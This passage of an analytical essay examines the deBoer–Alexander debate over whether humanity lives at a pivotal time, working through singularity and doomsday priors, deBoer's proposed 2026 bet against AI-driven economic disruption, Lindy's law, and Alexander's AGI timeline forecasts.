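Strictly, 30% is the expected number of such changes in a stretch that contains 15% of all progress. The chance of at least one is 28%. If each of the two changes had an 85% chance of falling outside the stretch, the chance that both did would be 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. With 6% to 9% in place of 15%, the chance of at least one is 12% to 17%.

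The definition describes a bigger change than its wording suggests. In Hanson's model, the economy grew more than a hundred times faster in each era than in the one before. Another change of the same relative size would make the world economy double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Two cases allow only a rough estimate of a rate. If revolutions arrive at random, with a constant chance per unit of progress, a standard 95% range for the rate gives a 4% to 66% chance of one in deBoer's lifetime. The number of cases is also debatable. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that fire, the domestication of animals and writing might qualify. Alexander answered that fire came before human history as he was defining it, and that domestication was part of agriculture. Other readers thought the information age had already been a singularity, in which case deBoer has lived through one. Karnofsky observes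 in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the record might show continuous acceleration instead of separate eras, which would leave no distinct events to count.

The same commenter pointed out that the 30% covers any change of this size, whatever causes it. A few decades ago most people would have expected the next one to involve nuclear energy. The more candidates there are, the smaller AI's share of the 30% is. Alexander agreed, though he said he had trouble thinking about it.

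A constant chance per unit of progress is also an assumption, and Hanson doesn't make it. He assumes the next transition will come after about as much growth as earlier ones did, so it becomes more likely as doublings accumulate. Different versions of this assumption give dates of 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120, two of which had already passed when he published them. Hanson also tested his preferred model on data up to 1900. It forecast 22-fold growth in output for the twentieth century, when the true figure was 37-fold, and it put the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such models are worse at predicting timing than growth rates.

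Finally, the 15% measures only the progress between deBoer's birth and 2024, and by Alexander's count no new era began in that time. Predicting the rest of deBoer's life requires an estimate of the progress still to come. If world output triples again over the next four decades, it will double about as many times in his remaining years as in his first forty-odd, and the figure for those years will be close to Alexander's. If growth keeps slowing, the figure will be lower. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, points out that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, but says no one can be sure that this one will.

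### Why 7% is not the chance of an apocalypse

For the apocalypse, Alexander goes back to counting people. If the world ended tomorrow, about 7% of all the humans who ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetimes. He compares this to the chance of being born in North America, which nobody finds absurdly small.

But the 7% figure applies only if humanity ends now. Alexander concedes that if humanity lasts for millions of years and trillions more people are born, those alive today will be a tiny fraction of the total. The 7% measures how surprised someone should be to find themselves in the last generation, and turning it into a probability of extinction requires some view about how likely the longer futures are. Alexander suspects that the doomsday argument could provide one, but he isn't sure how, and offers "maybe 7%" as a guess.

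Under Gott's rule, a process that has lasted for a length P has a chance of F/(P + F) of ending within a further length F. If we measure length in years, using deBoer's figure of 250,000 years so far, the chance that humanity ends in the next century is about 0.04%. If we measure it in births, with 117 billion so far and 13 billion more in the next century at the current pace of about 130 million a year, the chance is 13/130, or 10%. The same rule therefore gives an estimate 250 times as high when we count births instead of years.

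Standish's own doomsday calculation gave a 50% chance of an apocalypse by 2100. He assumed that population would grow exponentially until a sudden collapse, so the remaining births, and therefore the end, would come much sooner.

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defended this kind of reasoning with his own birth, at 11:30 in the morning on 7 November 1984. By doubling the elapsed time, he could estimate that a day lasts 23 hours, a month 14 days and a year 622 days, none of them wildly wrong. One reader replied that counting by calendar years and counting by birth order give irreconcilable answers for humanity. Another argued that his place in the birth order was not random, since he could not have been born in the distant past or future. Alexander's example shows that the method works when the draws are close to random. Births are spread fairly evenly over the hours and days,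 which anyone can check against other people's birthdays, but there is no such check for the whole sequence of human births because nobody knows how long it is.

The 10% also depends on rejecting the self-indication assumption. Gott's rule corresponds to a prior proportional to 1/N, where N is the total number of births. The doomsday argument multiplies this prior by another 1/N, and self-indication cancels that second factor. The remaining weights have no finite sum, so the rule gives no answer without a maximum for N. With a maximum of 200 trillion births, the chance that humanity ends in the next century is about 1.4%, and a higher maximum lowers it further. The 30% for a singularity doesn't use birth rank, so self-indication doesn't change it.

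### The evidence each prior demands

Reaching even odds from deBoer's prior requires a likelihood ratio of about 3,000. Starting from Alexander's 30%, the required ratio is only 70/30, or about 2.3, which is less than MacAskill's figure for a barely significant trial. If Alexander's prior were 12%, in line with the lowest of the long-run estimates, the required ratio would be about 7.

People who are unsure which way of counting is right should end up much nearer to Alexander than to deBoer. Ord made the general point in his interview with 80,000 Hours that if you give even 10% credence to the higher of two priors, your combined prior is at least a tenth as high. Here, 10% credence in Alexander's prior and 90% in deBoer's gives a combined prior of about 3% and a required ratio of about 32. DeBoer can insist on a ratio near 3,000 only if he is almost certain that technological revolutions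 are spread evenly over years.

Alexander doesn't want to rely much on his own prior either. He puts the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles at 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, but says that someone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward window should be nearly certain they were born there. The example works well against deBoer, whose figure of 1 in 3,000 is similarly small. It is less useful for judging AI, because the Hollywood sign is in only one city, while the evidence people cite for a coming transformation might also appear in a world where progress stalls.

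### The view from 1810, 1860 and 1910

DeBoer objects that Alexander's scheme would have made the 1810s, 1860s and 1910s look just as extraordinary, yet Alexander seems to think the present matters more.

The first half of this is roughly correct. In an alternative version of Hanson's model, output doubled about every 58 years between 1730 and 1903. Someone of deBoer's age in 1810 or 1860 would have lived through about three-quarters of a doubling, out of the ten or eleven since farming took over. That is about 7% of all progress up to then, compared with 9% for deBoer. But that person would have had only one earlier revolution to count, so their prior probability of another would have been less than half of ours.

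But these people would have been right. The 1810s and 1860s belong to the Industrial Revolution, and in the alternative model an even faster kind of growth took over in 1903. False alarms would have supported deBoer's argument better, but there are few of them before modern times when time is measured by progress. In forty years, a farmer in 1300 would have seen about a twentieth of a doubling, which is less than 1% of the progress since farming took over.

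The second half of deBoer's argument is stronger. Alexander's arithmetic doesn't show that the 2020s are more important than the 1860s, so anyone who believes they are needs to support that with evidence about AI.

A similar objection is more troubling for extinction, which can happen only once. When a billion people had been born, Gott's rule would have given them a 99% chance that humanity would end before its 117 billionth birth. That prediction would have been wrong, but those people make up less than 1% of everyone born so far, so the rule could fail all of them and still be right 99% of the time. Ord called the backward view the best objection to his own prior. Applied naively, that prior implies that the decisive moment almost certainly came long ago. He considered assuming that people's power over the future started low and grew, but worried that this would look like rigging the model.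 Alexander's progress clock has much the same effect, because it gives a Stone Age lifetime, which contained very little progress, almost no chance of being the decisive one.

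## 2025 and 2026: forecasts of AI's effects and a proposed bet

After 2024, deBoer and Alexander argued less about how to count history and more about AI itself. DeBoer's 2025 essay *The Rage of the AI Guy* begins with a post by Alexander about screening embryos for desirable traits. Alexander had asked whether people would still be growing old and injecting insulin for type 2 diabetes in 2070, when a baby born in 2025 would reach the average age of diagnosis. DeBoer admires the rest of the post for its care with evidence, but he is dismayed that Alexander could suggest in passing, with no analysis, that ageing might end within half a century.

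DeBoer considers this hope millenarian, meaning that it promises a rupture that will soon end the troubles of ordinary life. His examples include the Jacobins and a Xhosa girl whose people slaughtered their cattle because she told them it would drive out the British. A famine followed. He thinks the AI version draws on dissatisfaction with modern life and on the habit of overrating one's own time, which he had described in 2024. When believers reply that they have better reasons than earlier prophets had, he answers that those prophets also believed their reasons were better.

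This argument relies on how often such predictions come true rather than on the number of centuries, so forecasters can't dismiss it by changing the unit of time. But it has its own reference-class problem. Religious prophecies of a new age have nearly all failed, while forecasts about technologies already in use have a mixed record. The successes include forecasts about cars and electricity, which deBoer considers transformative.

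DeBoer's best comparison is the Human Genome Project. He says very clever people expected it to change human life permanently, and some futurists thought it would let us end death, but the results were "notoriously underwhelming". In a later interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he recalls a distinguished geneticist telling his high-school class in 1998 that the project would eliminate the job of doctor within ten years.

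The geneticists did sequence the genome, but they were wrong about how soon it would change medicine. Someone who relies on this comparison can therefore accept that AI will succeed technically and still doubt that it will transform society soon. DeBoer mostly doesn't take that position. He says that large language models cannot reason, that they invent facts more often as they get more powerful, and that ChatGPT lost at chess to a games console from 1978. These claims are about what the technology can do, and they could be wrong even if he is right about its effects.

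### Waiting to see the change

DeBoer says he will be impressed when people can show him the changes AI has made instead of telling him that they are coming. He points out that the car had remade the American landscape within 25 years of becoming a mass product, and that anyone on a hill above a town at night could see that the town had got electricity. By contrast, he doubts that viewers could tell a film shot in 2015 from one shot in 2025, unless the camera lingered on a phone or a car.

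Although a transformation that everyone could see would be overwhelming evidence for one, not seeing one in 2025 was weak evidence against it, because ChatGPT was less than three years old. Similarly, Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but an observer in 1911 would still have seen mostly horses. DeBoer's own account of American life has people getting around by horse and cart in the 1910s.

DeBoer accepts that it is early and that language models may yet change the world. In a long footnote he describes a scenario in which they don't: revenue lags behind investment, free models undercut paid ones, extra computing power yields diminishing gains, and companies find that people still have to check everything. He calls this "perfectly plausible", a milder claim than his 2024 statement that posterity would "almost certainly" not see the 2020s as a turning point.

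### The offer of February 2026

The essay also says that tomorrow being more or less like today is "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". In February 2026 deBoer offered a bet along these lines. According to the opening of the offer, which a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, he would stake $5,000 on the economy going three years without serious disruption from AI, and the loser would pay on 14 February 2029. He chose economic statistics because people can measure them, whereas he thinks terms like "the Singularity" and AGI (artificial general intelligence) let forecasters change their criteria later.

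DeBoer would win only if 17 conditions all held on that date. The full list is in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a prediction market on the outcome. These are the main ones:

| US measure | DeBoer wins only if |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | It is 18% or lower |
| Labour-force participation, ages 25–54 | It is 68% or higher |
| GDP after inflation | It is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level |
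| Nonfarm labour productivity | It grows by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over the three years |
| Occupations | No single "occupational category" loses half its jobs |
| Professional and business services | Employment falls by no more than 35% |
| S&P 500 share index | It is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level |

The other conditions cover inflation, profits, wages and inequality. Most of the limits are very wide. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years without breaking its limit. One Manifold user complained that deBoer would then win the bet even though such growth would support Alexander's view.

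DeBoer seems to have answered this objection in the comments under an essay by the economist Arnold Kling. Many people had told him that 18% unemployment was too safe a limit, but the pandemic had recently pushed the rate to 15% for reasons unrelated to AI. He found it hard to set limits that an ordinary catastrophe wouldn't break. The bet has no clause about causes, so Alexander could win it because of a war or an epidemic.

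The clause about occupations, by contrast, is too easy to break. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts American jobs into roughly 800 detailed occupations and 22 major groups. DeBoer didn't say which he meant, and Manifold users disagreed about it. One suggested that interpreters and translators were already vulnerable. If he meant the detailed occupations, he could lose the bet because of a single obscure one. Suppose each category independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years. The chance that at least one does so is about 2% for the major groups and 55% for the detailed occupations.

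Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, thinks this clause may have been rash, but otherwise gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. But he expects many or all of the limits to fall within six or eight years, and says that scepticism about AI would then be "the wrong place to stand".

Traders on Manifold also put deBoer's chances at about 60% in late February. In a separate market on the individual conditions, they gave the occupation clause a 71% chance of holding. Together, these estimates imply that if the occupation clause held, the other 16 conditions had about an 86% chance of all holding too (0.61 divided by 0.71). Most of the traders' doubt about deBoer therefore came from the occupation clause, which is ambiguously worded. In *zeshen's Shortform*, the LessWrong user zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except that clause.

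### Alexander's counter-offer

Alexander did not accept the three-year bet. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his reply that his median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that effects this large might take a few more years. He was willing to make the same bet for 2036.

In the interview on 18 February, according to TBPN Digest, deBoer called this a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. The bet was still unsettled then.

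The charge fits some people better than Alexander. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had said that same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, and a bet ending in 2029 would test that prediction well. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, but he says he told readers at the time that he gave events only about a 20% chance of moving that fast. So he hadn't retreated, though readers could reasonably take the title *AI 2027* as a prediction.

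A better reason for deBoer to refuse was that the same limits would be easier to exceed over ten years. GDP would pass the 35% limit at 3.1% growth a year, and productivity would pass 20% at 1.9% a year, so ordinary growth could have lost him the bet. A fair version for 2036 would have needed new limits, and nobody seems to have proposed any.

### Lindy's law and the S-curve

In May 2026 Alexander addressed the kind of levelling-off that deBoer had described in his footnote. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he agrees with the saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, a curve that rises steeply and then flattens into an S shape. The airspeed record, for example, climbed through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. But he thinks forecasters are bad at telling when the flattening will start. Energy forecasters kept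 predicting that growth in solar power was about to level off, and it kept growing. Early in 2026 a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to data on AI capabilities, and by Alexander's account the next model released showed that they had predicted the flattening too early.

Alexander recommends Lindy's law to people who distrust detailed models of AI progress. He dates the current trend from 2019, so in 2026 it was seven years old and, by this law, should last about seven more. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

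This is a Copernican argument in favour of fast AI progress. It treats the present as an ordinary moment in the trend, so anyone who says that progress is about to stall is claiming that the present is special. DeBoer's maxim that tomorrow will be like today doesn't settle the disagreement, because if AI capabilities have grown quickly every year since 2019, a tomorrow like today would bring more fast growth.

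DeBoer could use Lindy's law too. He dates the slowdown in economic growth from about 1970, which makes it 56 years old. The rule gives it only a 5% chance of ending within three years (3/59) and a 15% chance of ending within ten (10/66). So the rule implies that AI will probably keep improving for years and that the economy will probably keep growing slowly. Both could easily happen for a while. They conflict only if better AI starts to raise output a lot, and the rule doesn't predict when that will happen.

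The answer also depends on when the count begins. For someone who thinks the trend changed in late 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length, the rule gives a chance of just over one half that the new trend ends within two years. Alexander recommends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance", and says that understanding the process is better.

### Alexander's forecasts of June 2026

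The next month Alexander published his own forecast in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He reasons that models already know enough for most office work but get confused and need supervision, and that the length of task they can manage is growing exponentially. He thinks AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up its own development, or later if computing power runs short or current methods have a flaw that other limitations now hide.

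He treats the spread of AI through the economy separately. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable in them, but AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' did at the same stage, and AGI could do much of the work of installing itself. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a long gap. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" around then or in the early 2040s.

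With these numbers, Alexander supplies some of the analysis that deBoer had found missing from the post about embryos. The numbers also reflect a little of deBoer's view, because part of the probability that Alexander puts on dates after 2045 comes from what he calls the "Nothing Ever Happens" heuristic, though he describes his use of it as naive.

Elsewhere in the list he gives a 66% chance that the singularity is "intimately related" to our universe being a simulation. He argues that civilisations would be especially keen to simulate the period around a singularity, so people who find themselves close to one are more likely than others to be simulated. He reckons that his average reader is closer to the singularity than 99.99% of people who have ever lived. His own first objection to the argument is that it is "too weird". MacAskill took an apparently privileged position in time as a sign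 of bad reasoning, whereas Alexander takes it as evidence about what kind of universe he is in. Alexander's argument assumes that a singularity is near, so it can't be a reason to expect one.

#### What the three-year bet could show

One reader of Astral Codex Ten multiplied two of the forecasts. A 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of a gap under three years give 1 in 16, or about 6%, for AI doing half of knowledge work by 2030. The true figure on Alexander's numbers is a little higher, because AGI could also arrive in 2028 and spread faster. For February 2029, when deBoer's bet would end, it comes to roughly 4%. (This treats the two forecasts as independent and spreads each probability evenly over the years it covers.)

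Winning the bet would have given deBoer's view very little support, though losing it could have counted heavily against his view. Some of his limits would break well before AI did half of all knowledge work, so suppose that Alexander's view implies a 10% chance that AI breaks at least one of the 17 limits in time, and that deBoer's implies a 1% chance. The chance that all 17 hold is then 99% on deBoer's view and 90% on Alexander's. If they did hold, the likelihood ratio would be 1.1, and someone who started out undecided would become 52% confident in deBoer's view. If AI broke a limit, the ratio would be 10 in Alexander's favour, and the same person would become 91% confident in Alexander's view.

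Other people have made bets with longer windows. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll bet that US real GDP per person would not grow by 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. The bet has one condition, which an economic collapse can't trigger, whereas deBoer's offer had 17. Moll and a partner staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three believers in fast growth, who break even if their chance of winning is 20%.

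One of those three is MacAskill, who staked $10,000. The bet is consistent with his doubts about the hinge of history, since it is about how fast the world changes, not how much influence anyone has over its future.

Even 2033 is early for Alexander, whose most likely scenario puts explosive growth several years later. A bet between Karnofsky and the economist Bryan Caplan fits Alexander's dates better. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes the $5,000 wager, which runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, while Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did.

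### The record by December 2026

DeBoer's claims about what AI cannot do have held up poorly. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models could complete tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, about half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, on METR's mostly software tasks. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities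 certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is hard to reconcile with deBoer's statement that these systems have no "mental space in which reasoning could occur", or at least with the idea that this limits what they can do.

The economic figures are still well within his limits. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised government estimate (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). The upward revision reflected consumer spending and business investment in the AI build-out, so some of the growth came from building AI rather than using it. Three years at 4.3% would total about 13%, far below the 35% limit. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*,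 November 2026), less than the 2.7% that deBoer had discussed for 2025.

After 4% growth in the first year, GDP would have to grow by about 14% in each of the next two years to break its limit. After 2.1% growth in the first year, productivity would have to grow by an average of 8.4% a year over the next two to reach its three-year limit of 20%, which would also break the 8% limit for a single year.

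Both writers would have expected ordinary economic statistics in 2026, so these figures barely favour either of them. The progress in capabilities is better evidence, and it favours Alexander, who expected AI to keep improving quickly. But it doesn't refute the comparison with the Human Genome Project, where the science also worked but the social effects came slowly. The two men now disagree mainly about how long AI's social effects will take to arrive, and nobody has yet been able to observe that whole delay.

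Alexander's June figures may already be out of date. He said then that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, though he sided with its more cautious forecasters. The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) sharply shortened its forecasts. The update unanimously predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If Alexander has shortened his forecasts too, he should now see a higher chance that AI breaks one of deBoer's limits by February 2029, and the three-year bet would test his views better than it did when deBoer offered it.
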